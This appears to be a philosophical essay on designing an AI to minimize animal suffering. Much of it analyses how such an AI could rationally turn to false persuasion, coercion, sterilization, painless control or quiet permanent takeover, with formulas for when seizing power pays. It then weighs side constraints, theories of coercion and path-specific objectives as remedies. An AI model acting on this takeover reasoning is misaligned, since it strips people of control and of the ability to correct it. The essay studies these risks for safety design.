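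The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner made things up.

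In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original one.

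These experiments involved paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers, and giving away a pound is much easier than giving up chicken for life. Still, they suggest that an AI could persuade many people to support a ban, at least briefly, though it might have to keep talking to them to maintain that support. Persuasion alone doesn't take away anyone's choices, and someone who stops eating chicken after hearing good reasons is no worse off.

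A pure minimizer, however, would have no reason to limit itself to sound arguments. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, its only reason to be honest is that people might discover its lies and stop listening. The designer could reduce this danger by limiting the length and speed of the AI's writing, which removed AI's persuasive advantage in the experiments. But a much more capable system might be persuasive in few words.

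### Bans, force and limits on births

A ban would also apply to people whom substitutes and arguments had failed to sway. It would prevent most of the suffering on the farms it closed, but some farmers would continue illegally and some countries would refuse to join. Whether a ban on cruelty wrongs anyone is a separate question.

The AI could respond to refusal with coercion, such as threatening to cut off a country's electricity until it closed its farms. This could prevent the suffering that the ban had missed, but the fear and shortages would cause new suffering, and people would have a reason to hide their farms or attack the AI. If few farms remained, a pure minimizer that counted human suffering might well leave them alone.

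Limits on land use could forbid people to plant forests or to cut them down, since either change can increase or reduce the suffering of wild animals.

Limits on births would reduce everything that people do to animals. At the world average of 9.5 meat chickens slaughtered per person per year, someone who lives for 70 years accounts for about 665 chickens, which together live for some 770,000 hours. While people farm chickens, this seems to give the AI a strong reason to prevent births, but a successful ban would remove most of that reason. Whether fewer or more people would then better serve the AI's objective would depend mostly on how people affect wild animals.

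### Why a successful ban might not be enough

Suppose every country bans animal farming and the farms close. Someone with ordinary values would probably consider the problem solved. A pure minimizer would also take into account that people who are free to repeal the ban might do so.

An invented example shows how strong this reason could be. If people resumed farming, it would cause 100 units of suffering a year for 1,000 years, or 100,000 units altogether. Permanent control over humans would prevent this, at a total cost of 200 units of human suffering. If *r* is the chance that farming resumes, control leaves less expected suffering when

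$$100{,}000\,r>200,$$

so control wins once the chance of resumption exceeds 0.2%. If the designer has given human suffering zero weight, the right-hand side is zero and any chance at all is enough. Counting only added human suffering leaves the threshold at 0.2%.

Few people would claim to know that the chance of a reversal over centuries is below 1 in 500. But the example assumes that control hurts people very little. Its 200 units of suffering over 1,000 years average 0.2 units a year, compared with 100 for farming. If people suffered 20 units a year under control, the total would be 20,000 and the threshold would rise to 20%. At 100 units a year, control would never be worthwhile, however likely people were to resume farming. So the argument is strongest for control that people hardly notice or that later generations grow up with and accept.

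The AI could also make a return to farming less likely without governing anybody. It could keep substitutes excellent, or let the breeds of chicken that farmers use die out. If these steps cut the chance of resumption to 0.1%, leaving people free would cause 100 units of suffering on average, compared with 200 under control. Being ready to step in might reduce suffering further. If farming resumed and the AI stopped it within a year, the result would be 100 units of suffering instead of 100,000, plus any caused by stepping in. People would have to resume farming twice before this approach caused as much suffering as permanent control.

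### What disempowerment would involve

An AI that stands ready to step in has less control than one that governs everything. People could still hold elections, raise families and argue about taxes, and they might be richer and healthier than people are now. But they could never overrule the AI on farming, which is a limited form of disempowerment.

An AI with a veto over farming would have to protect that veto. Anyone able to switch off the AI, build a rival AI or build enough weapons could remove it. The AI would therefore have a reason to supervise AI research, computer manufacturing and armies, and to keep any elected government from controlling them. Its control could grow from one practice to most of what a society needs to govern itself.

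How far the AI restricted people would depend on the risks it saw and on how much each further restriction hurt them. If almost nobody wanted to farm animals again, an AI that aimed only to minimize suffering, including human suffering, might supervise people very little. But if many people later changed their minds, they could never be sure of being able to act on it, because the AI would have a reason to stop them whenever they were likely to succeed.

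### When taking control would pay

Whether an AI would try to take control also depends on its alternatives. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, analysed when seizing power would be rational for an AI, and a later essay by Carlsmith simplifies the analysis to three sets of conditions. The agency conditions are that the AI makes plans, carries them out consistently and considers plans that involve seizing power. The motivation conditions are that it cares about outcomes in the world, far enough ahead for power to be useful. The incentive condition is that it prefers its best plan for seizing power to its best plan that doesn't involve doing so.

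A very capable pure minimizer meets the conditions on agency and motivation, because it searches for whatever plan leaves the least suffering from now on. A designer could weaken the motivation by having the AI count only suffering in the next ten years. In the example, resumed farming would then cause 1,000 units of suffering. If control still caused 200 units in that time, it would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of resumption were above 20%. However, the AI would ignore everything that happened to animals after those ten years.

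The incentives depend on the chance of success and on four attitudes: how satisfied the AI is with the best peaceful plan, how much it wants what power would bring (ambition), how much it dislikes what it must do along the way (inhibition), and how much it dislikes failing. A pure minimizer measures all four in suffering. Let *S<sub>P</sub>* be the expected suffering under the best peaceful plan, *S<sub>W</sub>* the suffering if an attempt at control succeeds and *S<sub>L</sub>* the suffering if it fails. With a chance *p* of success, the AI makes the attempt if

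$$p\,S_W+(1-p)\,S_L<S_P.$$

Two common replies to the argument for control fit into this formula. One is that human resistance would hinder the AI. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, begins his case for worrying less about takeover by saying that violent takeover has drawbacks. People would fight, and if they won, they might switch the AI off and return to farming animals. The other reply is that the AI gains from cooperating while humans hold power. People could offer it a ban on animal farming and funding for research into substitutes, and withdraw both if it acted against them.

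In the table, a successful attempt leaves 200 units of suffering, as before, while after a failed one people farm animals for the full 1,000 years, causing 100,000 units. Each row assumes a different probability of farming under the best peaceful plan. The last two columns give the minimum chance of success the AI would need before trying, first if the attempt causes no suffering and then if the fighting causes 3,000 units whoever wins.

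| Chance of farming under the peaceful plan | Success needed if there is no fighting | Success needed if fighting causes 3,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (people refuse any ban) | Any chance | More than 3.0% |
| 5% | More than 95.2% | More than 98.2% |
| 1% | More than 99.2% | Never worthwhile |

If people agree to a ban that will probably last, even an AI with a 95% chance of overpowering them would rather keep the agreement, but if they refuse any ban, it has little to lose by trying. Compromise therefore protects people much better than defiance, as long as they are strong enough to make an attempt risky.

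Both replies fail if the AI becomes much stronger than everyone else. Carlsmith observes that an AI able to take over very easily, and in many different ways, hardly needs to consider failure and can probably find a way to power that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. In the formula, *p* approaches 1. If the AI can also take control quietly, the calculation no longer includes any fighting. Control then causes 200 units of suffering, while a peaceful plan with a 1% chance of renewed farming causes an expected 1,000, so the AI takes control. People no longer have anything to offer that it couldn't take. Only their suffering under control still counts against taking control, which brings back the 0.2% threshold, or leaves no threshold at all if human suffering has zero weight.

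Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges two sets of mathematical results that others have used to argue that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. This criticism matters for predictions about AI in general, but the argument here depends only on the one goal stipulated in the example and a calculation about what people with that much freedom might do.

### A level that counts as low enough

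Another reply is to change the objective so that the AI accepts any plan whose expected total suffering falls below some level, rather than always preferring less. Suppose the level is 1,000 units over the thousand years. A ban with a 0.5% chance of renewed farming leaves an expected 500 units, and control leaves 200. Both are below the level, so the AI has no reason to choose control over the ban.

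If the chance of renewed farming is 2%, the ban leaves 2,000 units of suffering on average. Of the two plans, only control is then acceptable, so the AI would take control, just as a pure minimizer would. The designer can raise the acceptable level, but the AI would then tolerate more suffering.

The AI's choice also depends on whether it must keep expected suffering below the limit or maximize the chance that actual suffering stays below it. With a 0.5% chance of renewed farming, the ban has a 99.5% chance of keeping suffering below 1,000 units. Control would raise this to nearly 100%, so an AI told to maximize the chance of success would choose control. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make spares. Carlsmith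 finds the example silly but instructive, because such a small gain in certainty could justify a takeover only if the takeover had almost no downside for the AI. That might be true for an AI far more powerful than humans.

An AI that really is content with its level could still cause trouble through what it builds. *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* describes a "lazy" AI with a modest target, such as having 32 paperclips, that creates a second AI to work tirelessly on making it more certain that the target is met. In the animal suffering example, the AI could bring expected suffering below 1,000 units by building a pure minimizer to guard the ban, and the level doesn't rule this out.

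The designer therefore also needs a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. She might tell the AI to pick the one that leaves people the most control over their own affairs. With a 0.5% chance of renewed farming, the AI would choose the ban. Unlike the replies about resistance and cooperation, this rule doesn't depend on people being strong, because however powerful it became, the AI couldn't take control of people and also leave them in charge. But the rule only chooses among plans that already meet the level, and leaving people in charge would no longer meet it if they became likely enough to farm again.

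## Rules against harming or coercing humans

A designer who wants to protect people no matter how much suffering they might cause can add side constraints, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would lead to a better total outcome. She first has to decide which human choices the constraints should protect, because some have little claim to protection.

### Choices that the law already restricts

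Few people think a court wrongs a man by fining him for beating his horse for enjoyment. Britain has had a law against this kind of cruelty since Martin's Act of 1822, which the animal campaigner Salt (1922) called the first of its kind. Such laws usually don't restrict standard farm practices, but they rest on the idea that a state may restrict people for an animal's sake.

John Stuart Mill, one of the best-known defenders of individual liberty, held that society may interfere with a person's liberty only for self-protection, and never merely for that person's own good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. But he also wanted the law to limit children's working hours, because letting children make contracts let other people force them to work. In *Principles of Political Economy with Some of Their Applications to Social Philosophy*, he wrote that the reasons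 for protecting children by law apply "not less strongly" to animals.

So a rule that protected every human choice would protect more than Mill did. One way to draw the line is to ask why choices matter. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to the philosopher Robert Nozick, reads his side constraints as protecting people's capacity to plan their lives and act on those plans. The man keeps that capacity when a court stops him from beating his horse. A farmer who has to give up cages mostly keeps it too, although he may lose a business he spent 30 years building. People who can never again overrule an AI lose much more of it. On this view, the exemption should protect people's power to decide how they live and what laws they live under more strongly than it protects any single practice that hurts animals.

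### Defence of others

Mill was discussing what a legislature may do. A different argument would justify force without any law. A passer-by who sees a man strangling a child may use force to stop him, even if it hurts him. The force has to be necessary, meaning nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning it doesn't do too much harm compared with the harm it prevents. How much force is permissible may also depend on how responsible the attacker is.

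Hardman (2021), in *In Defense of Direct Action*, extends this reasoning to animals and concludes that coercive force against people who would harm them is permissible unless there is some other reason against it. *Animal rights and self-defense theory* draws on Jeff McMahan's point that if a fetus had the full moral rights of a person, other people would have a right to defend it from abortion. The same would hold for pigs if they had such rights.

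Many philosophers see this as a reason to doubt that animals have such rights. Justice Everywhere's *If animals have rights, why not bomb slaughterhouses?* calls this worry the militancy objection: animal rights would seem to call for civil war, which is absurd. Blake Hereth's *Animal Rights Pacifism* (2021) rejects three of four replies, including that animals' rights are too weak to justify killing in their defence. Hereth defends radical pacifism, the view that even a murderous attacker does not make himself liable to harm. The Justice Everywhere essay finds pacifism unsatisfying because people who renounce violence allow much greater violence against animals to continue.

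In *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, Manson makes the milder argument that if people may destroy an attacker's weapon, activists may sometimes sabotage equipment, as the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society did to whaling ships. Besides necessity and proportionality, Manson requires a just cause, a reasonable chance of success and care to target the right people or property.

To protect caged hens, an AI could disable a farm's machinery, open the cages or injure the farmer. If disabling the machinery is enough, injuring the farmer is unnecessary. Harm to the hens matters too, since opening the cages might expose them to foxes. Milburn and Van Goozen argue similarly that judgements of necessity and proportionality in war should include harm to animals.

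A pure minimizer would follow some of these conditions without a rule, because it has no reason to cause avoidable suffering. But it would compare measures only by how much suffering they cause. If a heavy fine would make the farmer miserable and comfortable confinement would not, it would treat confinement as the milder measure. It would also be willing to impose the burden on someone who had nothing to do with the farm. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, suggests that causing an uninvolved person slight discomfort might be acceptable if it saved 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. But he rejects the principle that people may make someone suffer whenever this prevents slightly greater suffering elsewhere, even when the suffering prevented is another person's. A minimizer that weights everyone's suffering equally acts on that principle.

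People who eat meat can reply that they are only remotely responsible. The farmer confines the hens and a slaughterhouse worker kills them, while a shopper pays for a bird that is already dead. Using force on the shopper can't save that bird and would at most slightly reduce future demand. This is a good reason not to use force on shoppers, but it isn't a reason to keep the farms open. If a government closes them, the shopper loses chicken without anyone using force on her, and her disappointment counts only as one drawback of the closure.

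Automation could make responsibility harder to assign. Nautilus points out that Britain's Animal Welfare Act places the duty to meet an animal's needs on "a person". If machines ran a whole farm, perhaps nobody would be legally responsible for the animals.

### Whether an AI may stop a practice

Even if caged farming is wrong and somebody may stop it by force, it doesn't follow that an AI may. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long tradition of limiting who may coerce. Aquinas held that the power to coerce belongs to the whole people or a public official, and that private persons have only lesser versions, such as the authority of a head of household. Locke thought that people may resist a magistrate who exceeds his legal powers just as they would resist a robber. He also thought it worse to be exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than to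 that of 100,000 separate men. A powerful AI that answered to nobody would be more like the commander.

Kant thought that people who disagree about their rights need a judge with the authority to settle the dispute. People disagree similarly about how much animals matter, and an AI that imposed its own answer would be both judging the dispute and enforcing its judgment.

Supporters of the AI could reply that a passer-by doesn't need a judge's permission to save a child, and that slavery's legality was no reason to leave people enslaved. This reply is strong where the wrong is clear. But the passer-by acts once and can be taken to court afterwards, while the AI would act everywhere and indefinitely. The AI might also be mistaken about animals' moral weight, which is highly uncertain. Voters could replace a legislature that made the same mistake.

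Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has three tests for whether a use of power is legitimate: whether the process is widely recognized as fair, whether anyone can hold the powerful party to account, and whether that party acts openly. An AI could pass all three by publishing its evidence against cages and publicly arguing for a ban. Cutting off farms' electricity would fail the first two, even if the AI announced the plan in advance.

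A legislature could also ban cages and appoint the AI as an inspector with authority to close farms that broke the law. That authority would end if the legislature repealed the ban, but an AI that only minimized suffering would keep closing farms unless stopping led to less suffering. The designer therefore still needs rules about what the AI may do to people.

### Four rules in order of strength

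Anthropic's "hard constraints" show how a side constraint can work. The model is supposed to rule out the forbidden acts before it weighs anything else. The constraints restrict the model's own actions and are not goals for it to promote, so it must never help with a bioweapons attack but is not required to prevent every such attack. The distinction matters for coercion because an AI with the goal of minimizing coercion might threaten one government to stop it from threatening others, whereas a constraint against coercion would forbid that threat.

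The table compares four possible constraints, from weakest to strongest.

| The AI must never | How it could still end chicken farming | Reasonable acts the rule would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a human | Confining people or sterilizing them | Shooting a gunman to save his hostages |
| Make a human suffer | Painless control, such as a drug that removes the taste for meat | Fining a man who beats his horse, if the fine upsets him |
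| Coerce a human | Deception, or buying up all the chicken feed | Arresting a man who beats his horse |
| Reduce anyone's options | Persuasion, or a substitute so good that farmers choose to stop | Enforcing almost any law |

A rule against killing would not stop the AI from sterilizing everyone through the water supply, which would end farming within about a century because no farmers would be left. Such a rule also has to deal with risk. If a worldwide plan gave each of 8 billion people a one in a million chance of dying, it would kill about 8,000 people on average. A rule that ignored risks this small would allow those deaths, while one that forbade any risk of death would stop the AI from driving a lorry. Anthropic applies its constraints mainly where its AI knows or thinks it quite likely that it is doing something forbidden, and leaves less certain cases to the AI's judgement, but a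 pure minimizer would judge those cases by suffering alone.

If "harm" means suffering, a rule against harming humans still permits controlling them painlessly. Nozick asks whether it would be all right to use genetic engineering to breed "natural slaves who would be contented with their lots". An AI could breed contented people who never wanted meat, and might argue that it hadn't harmed them because they would not otherwise exist. Nozick answers a similar argument with the example of a couple who want an extra child in order to eat it at the age of three. The child would not otherwise exist, but once it does, it has claims against its parents. The designer could define harm to include losing control over one's own life, but would then have to specify which kinds of control count.

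A rule against coercion should cover both direct force and threats, including threats that fail. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does, and separates it from persuasion and manipulation. Nozick's influential 1969 account is narrower. It leaves out direct force and counts a threat as coercion only if the victim gives in. If the designer based the rule on Nozick's account, the AI could weld a farm's gates shut without breaking the rule.

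Even under rules against harming or coercing humans, the AI could lie, or it could buy the world's supply of chicken feed and let the farms close, without threatening anyone. Nozick asked whether making an act impossible in advance counts as coercing people not to do it, but left the question open.

The AI could also pay farmers to retire. Most theorists think offers don't coerce, because they add to a person's options, but Kiener describes two exceptions. David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it also keeps the other person from something better. Joel Feinberg's example of a coercive offer is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. The millionaire did nothing to cause her situation, but she has no acceptable way to refuse. By Feinberg's standard, an AI that offered insulin only to diabetic farmers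 who closed their farms would be coercing them, even if it had invented the insulin.

A rule against reducing anyone's options would prevent this, but it would also forbid far too much. The AI could not stop a man from beating his horse, or even sell a substitute if that put an unwilling farmer out of business. *Are Markets Coercive?* describes a related problem with theories on which property is coercive because the state enforces an owner's right to exclude others. By the same reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it.

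If the designer protected only the options that people are entitled to have, the AI would have to decide whether people are entitled to farm animals, which is a question she did not want it to decide. A better rule would forbid force, threats, deception and cornering supplies, except when the AI enforces a law that people passed freely and can repeal. People could then have laws against cruelty without giving the AI power to make its own laws. The rule would also have to stop the AI from paying people or building other machines to do what it may not do itself.

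### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

Nozick considered a simpler formula, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under it, people may sacrifice an animal only if others gain more than the animal loses. They may not sacrifice a human at all, or only under far more stringent conditions, and never for the benefit of animals. Nozick thought the formula gave animals too little protection, but a designer could still combine its rule about people with the goal of minimizing animal suffering.

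How well Nozick's formula, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people," protects human agency depends on how it is read. Nozick writes that under the formula nothing may be inflicted on people for the sake of animals, and he asks whether that rules out penalties for cruelty. Taken literally, it does, so the AI could not stop anyone from caging hens or even help to fine a man who beats his horse.

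Nozick also puts the formula in terms of using or sacrificing people for others' benefit. Closing a cage farm doesn't use the farmer, because the hens would be just as well off if he had never existed. If the constraint forbids only using people, it permits the AI to close every farm on Earth, which the other reading forbids.

The formula handles painless control better. If its constraints protect people's capacity to plan their lives, as Essential Scholars holds, then drugging or deceiving people violates those constraints even when nobody suffers.

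Nozick suspected that the constraint should relax somewhat when enough animals are at stake, and gave the example of 10,000 animals. Farming kills about that many for each human over a 70-year life, or about 140 a year, mostly shrimps and insects. Wild insects outnumber humans by more than 100 million to one. If insects counted and the constraint weakened as the number of animals grew, it would protect people from very little. A constraint that never relaxed would protect them better, but it would forbid even a small fine, no matter how much animal suffering the fine would prevent.

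### When refusal becomes prohibition

An AI may be able to achieve its objective without doing anything to people, for example by declining a company's request to run a slaughterhouse. If people can run the slaughterhouse themselves, the company hires workers and people go on eating chicken, so the refusal takes away nothing they would have had without the AI. Declining is also always compatible with Anthropic's hard constraints, although Anthropic warns that refusing too much has serious downsides.

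Now suppose AI runs the economy. Anima International thinks that AI systems will probably make most decisions about animals once they outperform the best humans at every cognitive task, because keeping humans involved would make the decisions worse. After 50 years, perhaps nobody would remember how to run a slaughterhouse, and the AI would also control the feed, the lorries and the electricity. If it then declined to run slaughterhouses, people would have no farmed meat, so the same refusal as before would have the effect of a ban.

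Anthropic values refusal as a check on power. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the company wants its model to see itself as one of the "many hands" that can refuse. This check works when the work is spread among many independent people. If one AI does most of it, that AI can block whatever it refuses to do.

Whether such a refusal coerces anyone depends on the baseline. A threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than the baseline if they don't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is not to be beaten or enslaved at all.

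Other baselines leave out the person making the proposal. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Harry Frankfurt's theory, calls his version the "subtraction baseline". A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. This idea is difficult to apply to an AI because someone must decide whether to subtract the AI from today's world or from history.

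The table covers a hypothetical case in which the AI has run all slaughterhouses for 50 years and then stops. It shows whether people end up worse off relative to each baseline.

| Baseline | People can take over | Only the AI can run them |
|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | Slightly, during the change | Yes |
| What would happen if the AI vanished today | No | No |
| What would have happened if nobody had built the AI | No | Yes |
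| What people are owed, if they have no claim to farmed meat | No | No |
| What people are owed, if they should be able to decide about farming themselves | No | Yes |

The baselines give similar results when people can take over but very different ones when they can't. Nozick chose between what usually happens and what people are owed by using whichever the person receiving the proposal prefers. Meat-eaters would prefer a baseline that makes the AI's refusal a threat. But preferences are a poor guide, because people can want almost anything. Michael Gorr proposed relying on them in every case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a worker who would like to be paid for doing nothing could then call dismissal a coercive threat.

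Alan Wertheimer preferred a moral test, under which a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to leave them worse off than they ought to be and gives them no reasonable choice but to comply. The test works fairly well in court, because judges can draw on an established body of rights. An AI constrained by it would have to decide for itself what people are owed, and if its only objective were to minimize suffering, it might well conclude that nobody is owed farmed meat. It could then refuse to provide any and still judge that it had coerced no one.

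Non-moral theories avoid this by treating coercion as a matter of fact and its justification as a separate question. On these theories, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, and is usually right to. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) presents an alternative to Nozick's focus on pressure. On Anderson's account, one party coerces another by using much greater power to limit what the other can do, so no baseline is needed. If only an AI could run slaughterhouses, and it stopped running them to end meat-eating, it would plausibly be coercing people in this sense. Whether it was justified would depend on how it had benefited the hens and who had given it the authority.

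The last baseline in the table is probably the most useful for a designer. People may have no right to make the AI kill chickens for them, but they should be able to decide about farming without its permission. The AI could then decline to run slaughterhouses as long as it gave enough notice, handed over the buildings and taught people how to use them. The drawback is that this makes an AI built to reduce suffering help people cause it. Refusal also becomes prohibition by degrees. If meat from farms that people ran themselves cost twice as much, most people could still buy it, but few could at 50 times the price.

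Without the requirement, a pure minimizer could end animal farming using no force, threats or lies. It could run slaughterhouses so cheaply that every human competitor closed, then stop once nobody else knew how to do the work. The animals killed in the meantime would count against the plan, but ending farming permanently could easily outweigh that harm.

### The household robot

The same problem can arise with a robot that buys and cooks food for a family that eats meat, an example Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse consider in their Nautilus article. They object to a robot that serves only vegan meals, both because of the family's autonomy and because such a robot would lose market share and soon go out of production, which would defeat its purpose. But they think it would also be wrong for the robot to accept whatever amount of factory-farmed meat the family wants, and that it should try to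 "tilt the balance to some degree".

Suppose the family eats chicken five nights a week and the robot suggests lentils for one of them. If the family can easily say no, this is persuasion, and nobody loses an option. If the robot falsely claims that the shop has run out of chicken, it is manipulating them. If it refuses to cook chicken, they can cook it themselves, unless the robot also controls the shopping or they have never learned to cook.

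Small tilts in meal choices can have a large total effect. If people everywhere ate a fifth less chicken, farms would need to raise about 15 billion fewer birds a year. Robots could produce that change without any legislature discussing it. If each family knew about the tilt and could switch it off, it would be hard to say that anyone had lost control. People would have much more reason to object if the tilt were hidden, or if every robot on sale had the same one. Singer and Tse also discuss AI that plans meals for schools and hospitals, where the people eating usually have less choice. The school or hospital should be able to see the tilt and reject it.

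Singer and Tse's two reasons for restraint are the family's autonomy and the risk of losing market share. Autonomy matters whether or not the family can buy another robot, but the market risk disappears if every robot behaves the same way. Without competition, a pure minimizer would therefore have much less reason to let the family have chicken.

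## Objectives that ignore, value or defer to human choices

A household robot designed to minimize suffering still has a reason to get the family to eat lentils instead of chicken, even if it is forbidden to lie about the chicken or refuse to cook it. The designer could try to remove that reason by changing the robot's objective. She could have it ignore whatever happens through human choices, or ignore suffering it did not cause. She could also have it count lost autonomy as bad, along with suffering, or give animals only as much weight as people want them to have.

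### Ignoring effects that pass through human choices

A human-mediated effect is a consequence of the AI's action that happens through a choice a human then makes. If the AI persuades a farmer to open his barn doors, the hens' relief is a human-mediated effect. An AI whose objective ignored such effects would gain nothing by persuading, tricking or threatening the farmer.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to build an objective like this. One problem it considers is a recommendation system that makes its users' tastes more predictable, because predictable users are easier to please. Nobody can easily write down which tastes people ought to have, so Farquhar et al. would rather the system had no incentive to influence tastes. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy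 to do damage by influencing it on purpose. People's decisions about animals fit that description fairly well.

The method starts from a diagram of what affects what:

```
AI's action -----------------------------> animal suffering
     |                                            ^
     |                                            |
     +------ X ------> human choices -------------+
                       (fixed at a default)
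```

An AI can have an incentive to control human choices only if a path runs from its action, through those choices, to what it minimizes. The X marks the arrow that the designer removes from the AI's calculation. People will still react to what the AI does, but it scores each plan as if they made the choices they would have made if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing.

In symbols, let *S* be total suffering, *a* the AI's action, *ā* the default action and *H(a)* the choices people make if the AI does *a*. An ordinary minimizer looks for the action with the lowest expected value of *S(a, H(a))*. With a path-specific objective, the AI minimizes

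$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[S(a,\,H(\bar a))\bigr]$$

In a demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects the 10. The path-specific agent values the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it assigns that path no value and takes the long one. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

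Suppose an AI runs the mills that supply chicken feed and can switch them to a new crop. The crop is gentler on the hens' stomachs, which directly averts 10 units of suffering. It is also cheap, so farmers keep more hens, which adds 50 units. Farmers would not have kept more hens under the default, so the AI counts only the 10 units averted and makes the switch, which raises total suffering by 40 units.

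The table compares the crop with three other invented plans. A minus sign means less animal suffering. The substitute and the threats each add one unit directly, because factories and machinery hurt a few animals.

| Plan | Direct effect | Effect through human choices | Actual change | Change the AI counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the new feed crop | −10 | +50 | +40 | −10 |
| Sell an excellent egg substitute | +1 | −80 | −79 | +1 |
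| Threaten farmers until they close | +1 | −90 | −89 | +1 |
| Take the hens away at night | −90 | +30 | −60 | −90 |

The objective gives the AI no reason to threaten anybody, as the designer wanted. But it also gives the AI no reason to reduce suffering gently by selling the egg substitute, because that helps hens only if people choose to buy it.

The AI ranks taking the hens away as the best plan. This plan works whatever the farmers decide, so the AI counts the full 90 and ignores the new hens they will buy. People could still make decisions, but the AI would stop those decisions from having any effect. The designer could prevent this by also fixing the number of hens on each farm at its default. The AI would then gain nothing by removing hens, and it would still count the feed crop as an improvement.

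The method protects people from being killed for the suffering their choices cause. If the AI killed a farmer, its calculation would still include the choices he would have made, and therefore his hens' suffering. But his own pain is not a choice, so killing him could still lower the calculated total, and the designer would still have to exempt humans as sufferers.

She might try counting human-mediated effects only when they add suffering. The AI would then reject introducing the feed crop alone, which scores +40, and it would still get no credit for threats. But it could do better than rejecting the crop by introducing it and forcibly stopping farmers from expanding their flocks, which scores −10. The AI would again have a reason to control people, this time to prevent the side effects of its own plan.

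Choosing the default is difficult too. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under some trustworthy policy, applying a rule for how the delicate part of the world usually changes, or freezing it as it is. They consider the simulation the most principled option, but it would have to predict what 8 billion people would eat, plant and build without the AI. Experiments can't establish this beyond a single step, so a designer would need further assumptions. Freezing is easier, but after 30 years the AI would still be planning for today's farms unless someone updated the default.

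The researchers also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumed that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the system's incentive to change users' tastes made those tastes drift more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. But it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

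Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They think political preferences might be stable, because these already withstand pressure from many directions. The number of hens farmers keep is not stable in this sense, because it changes with the price of feed.

So this objective protects people from deliberate steering by the AI, but it protects their farms only if the designer also fixes those at a default. The suffering that depends on human choices remains, and the AI may accidentally add to it.

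### Counting only the suffering the AI causes

The designer could instead have the AI count only the suffering it causes itself, so it would ignore the suffering a farmer causes by caging animals. This is a poor goal, because the AI could achieve it perfectly by doing nothing. It makes more sense as a limit on an AI with some other job, such as cooking dinner or running a warehouse.

The designer then has to define what the AI caused. Suppose it supplies feed to a farm whose hens suffer 100 units a year. An obvious test is whether the suffering would have happened without the AI. If the farm has no other supplier, the AI caused all 100 units, but so did the farmer, because the suffering would not have happened without him either. If a rival would have supplied the feed instead, the AI caused none of the suffering, even though it delivered all the feed. If that rival is another AI with the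 same objective, each could supply half the world's farms and count none of the suffering there.

Another test is to trace the suffering back to the last free human choice. By this test, the farmer, not the AI, caused all of it. The AI could also design smaller cages or breed faster-growing birds without counting the resulting suffering, as long as a human ordered the work.

The designer could also divide the suffering between everyone involved. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages how much each party adds to the total when it joins, across every possible order of joining. If the total is 100 units and both the AI and the farmer are necessary, each gets 50. If a rival supplier is ready to replace the AI, the farmer gets about 67 and the AI about 17, and the rival also gets about 17 although it did nothing.

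| How the designer assigns suffering | Units the AI counts if it is the only supplier | Units the AI counts if a rival would have stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Would it have happened without the AI? | 100 | 0 |
| Who made the last free human choice? | 0 | 0 |
| Average contribution | 50 | 17 |

The first test also has trouble with animals not yet born, as the baseline for added human suffering did with people. Meat chickens live for only a few weeks, so within months most of the birds alive would never have existed without the AI. If the designer applied the test to each bird, the AI would count as a cause of everything those birds suffered. She would do better to compare total suffering with and without the AI, though she would again have to predict how the world would have gone without it.

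*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, by Moret, describes a scale that runs from agents who want to cause suffering, through agents who knowingly cause it in pursuit of something else, to agents who don't know they are causing it. Most suffering on farms belongs in the middle, since farmers generally want to produce food, not to make animals suffer. An AI that counted only intended suffering would therefore ignore nearly all of the suffering on farms. Moret also distinguishes the suffering a superintelligence causes from the suffering it allows others to cause, and wants it to prevent astronomical suffering of both kinds. If allowing suffering were treated as causing it, the AI would be responsible for every farm it could have closed, and the exemption for human choices would disappear.

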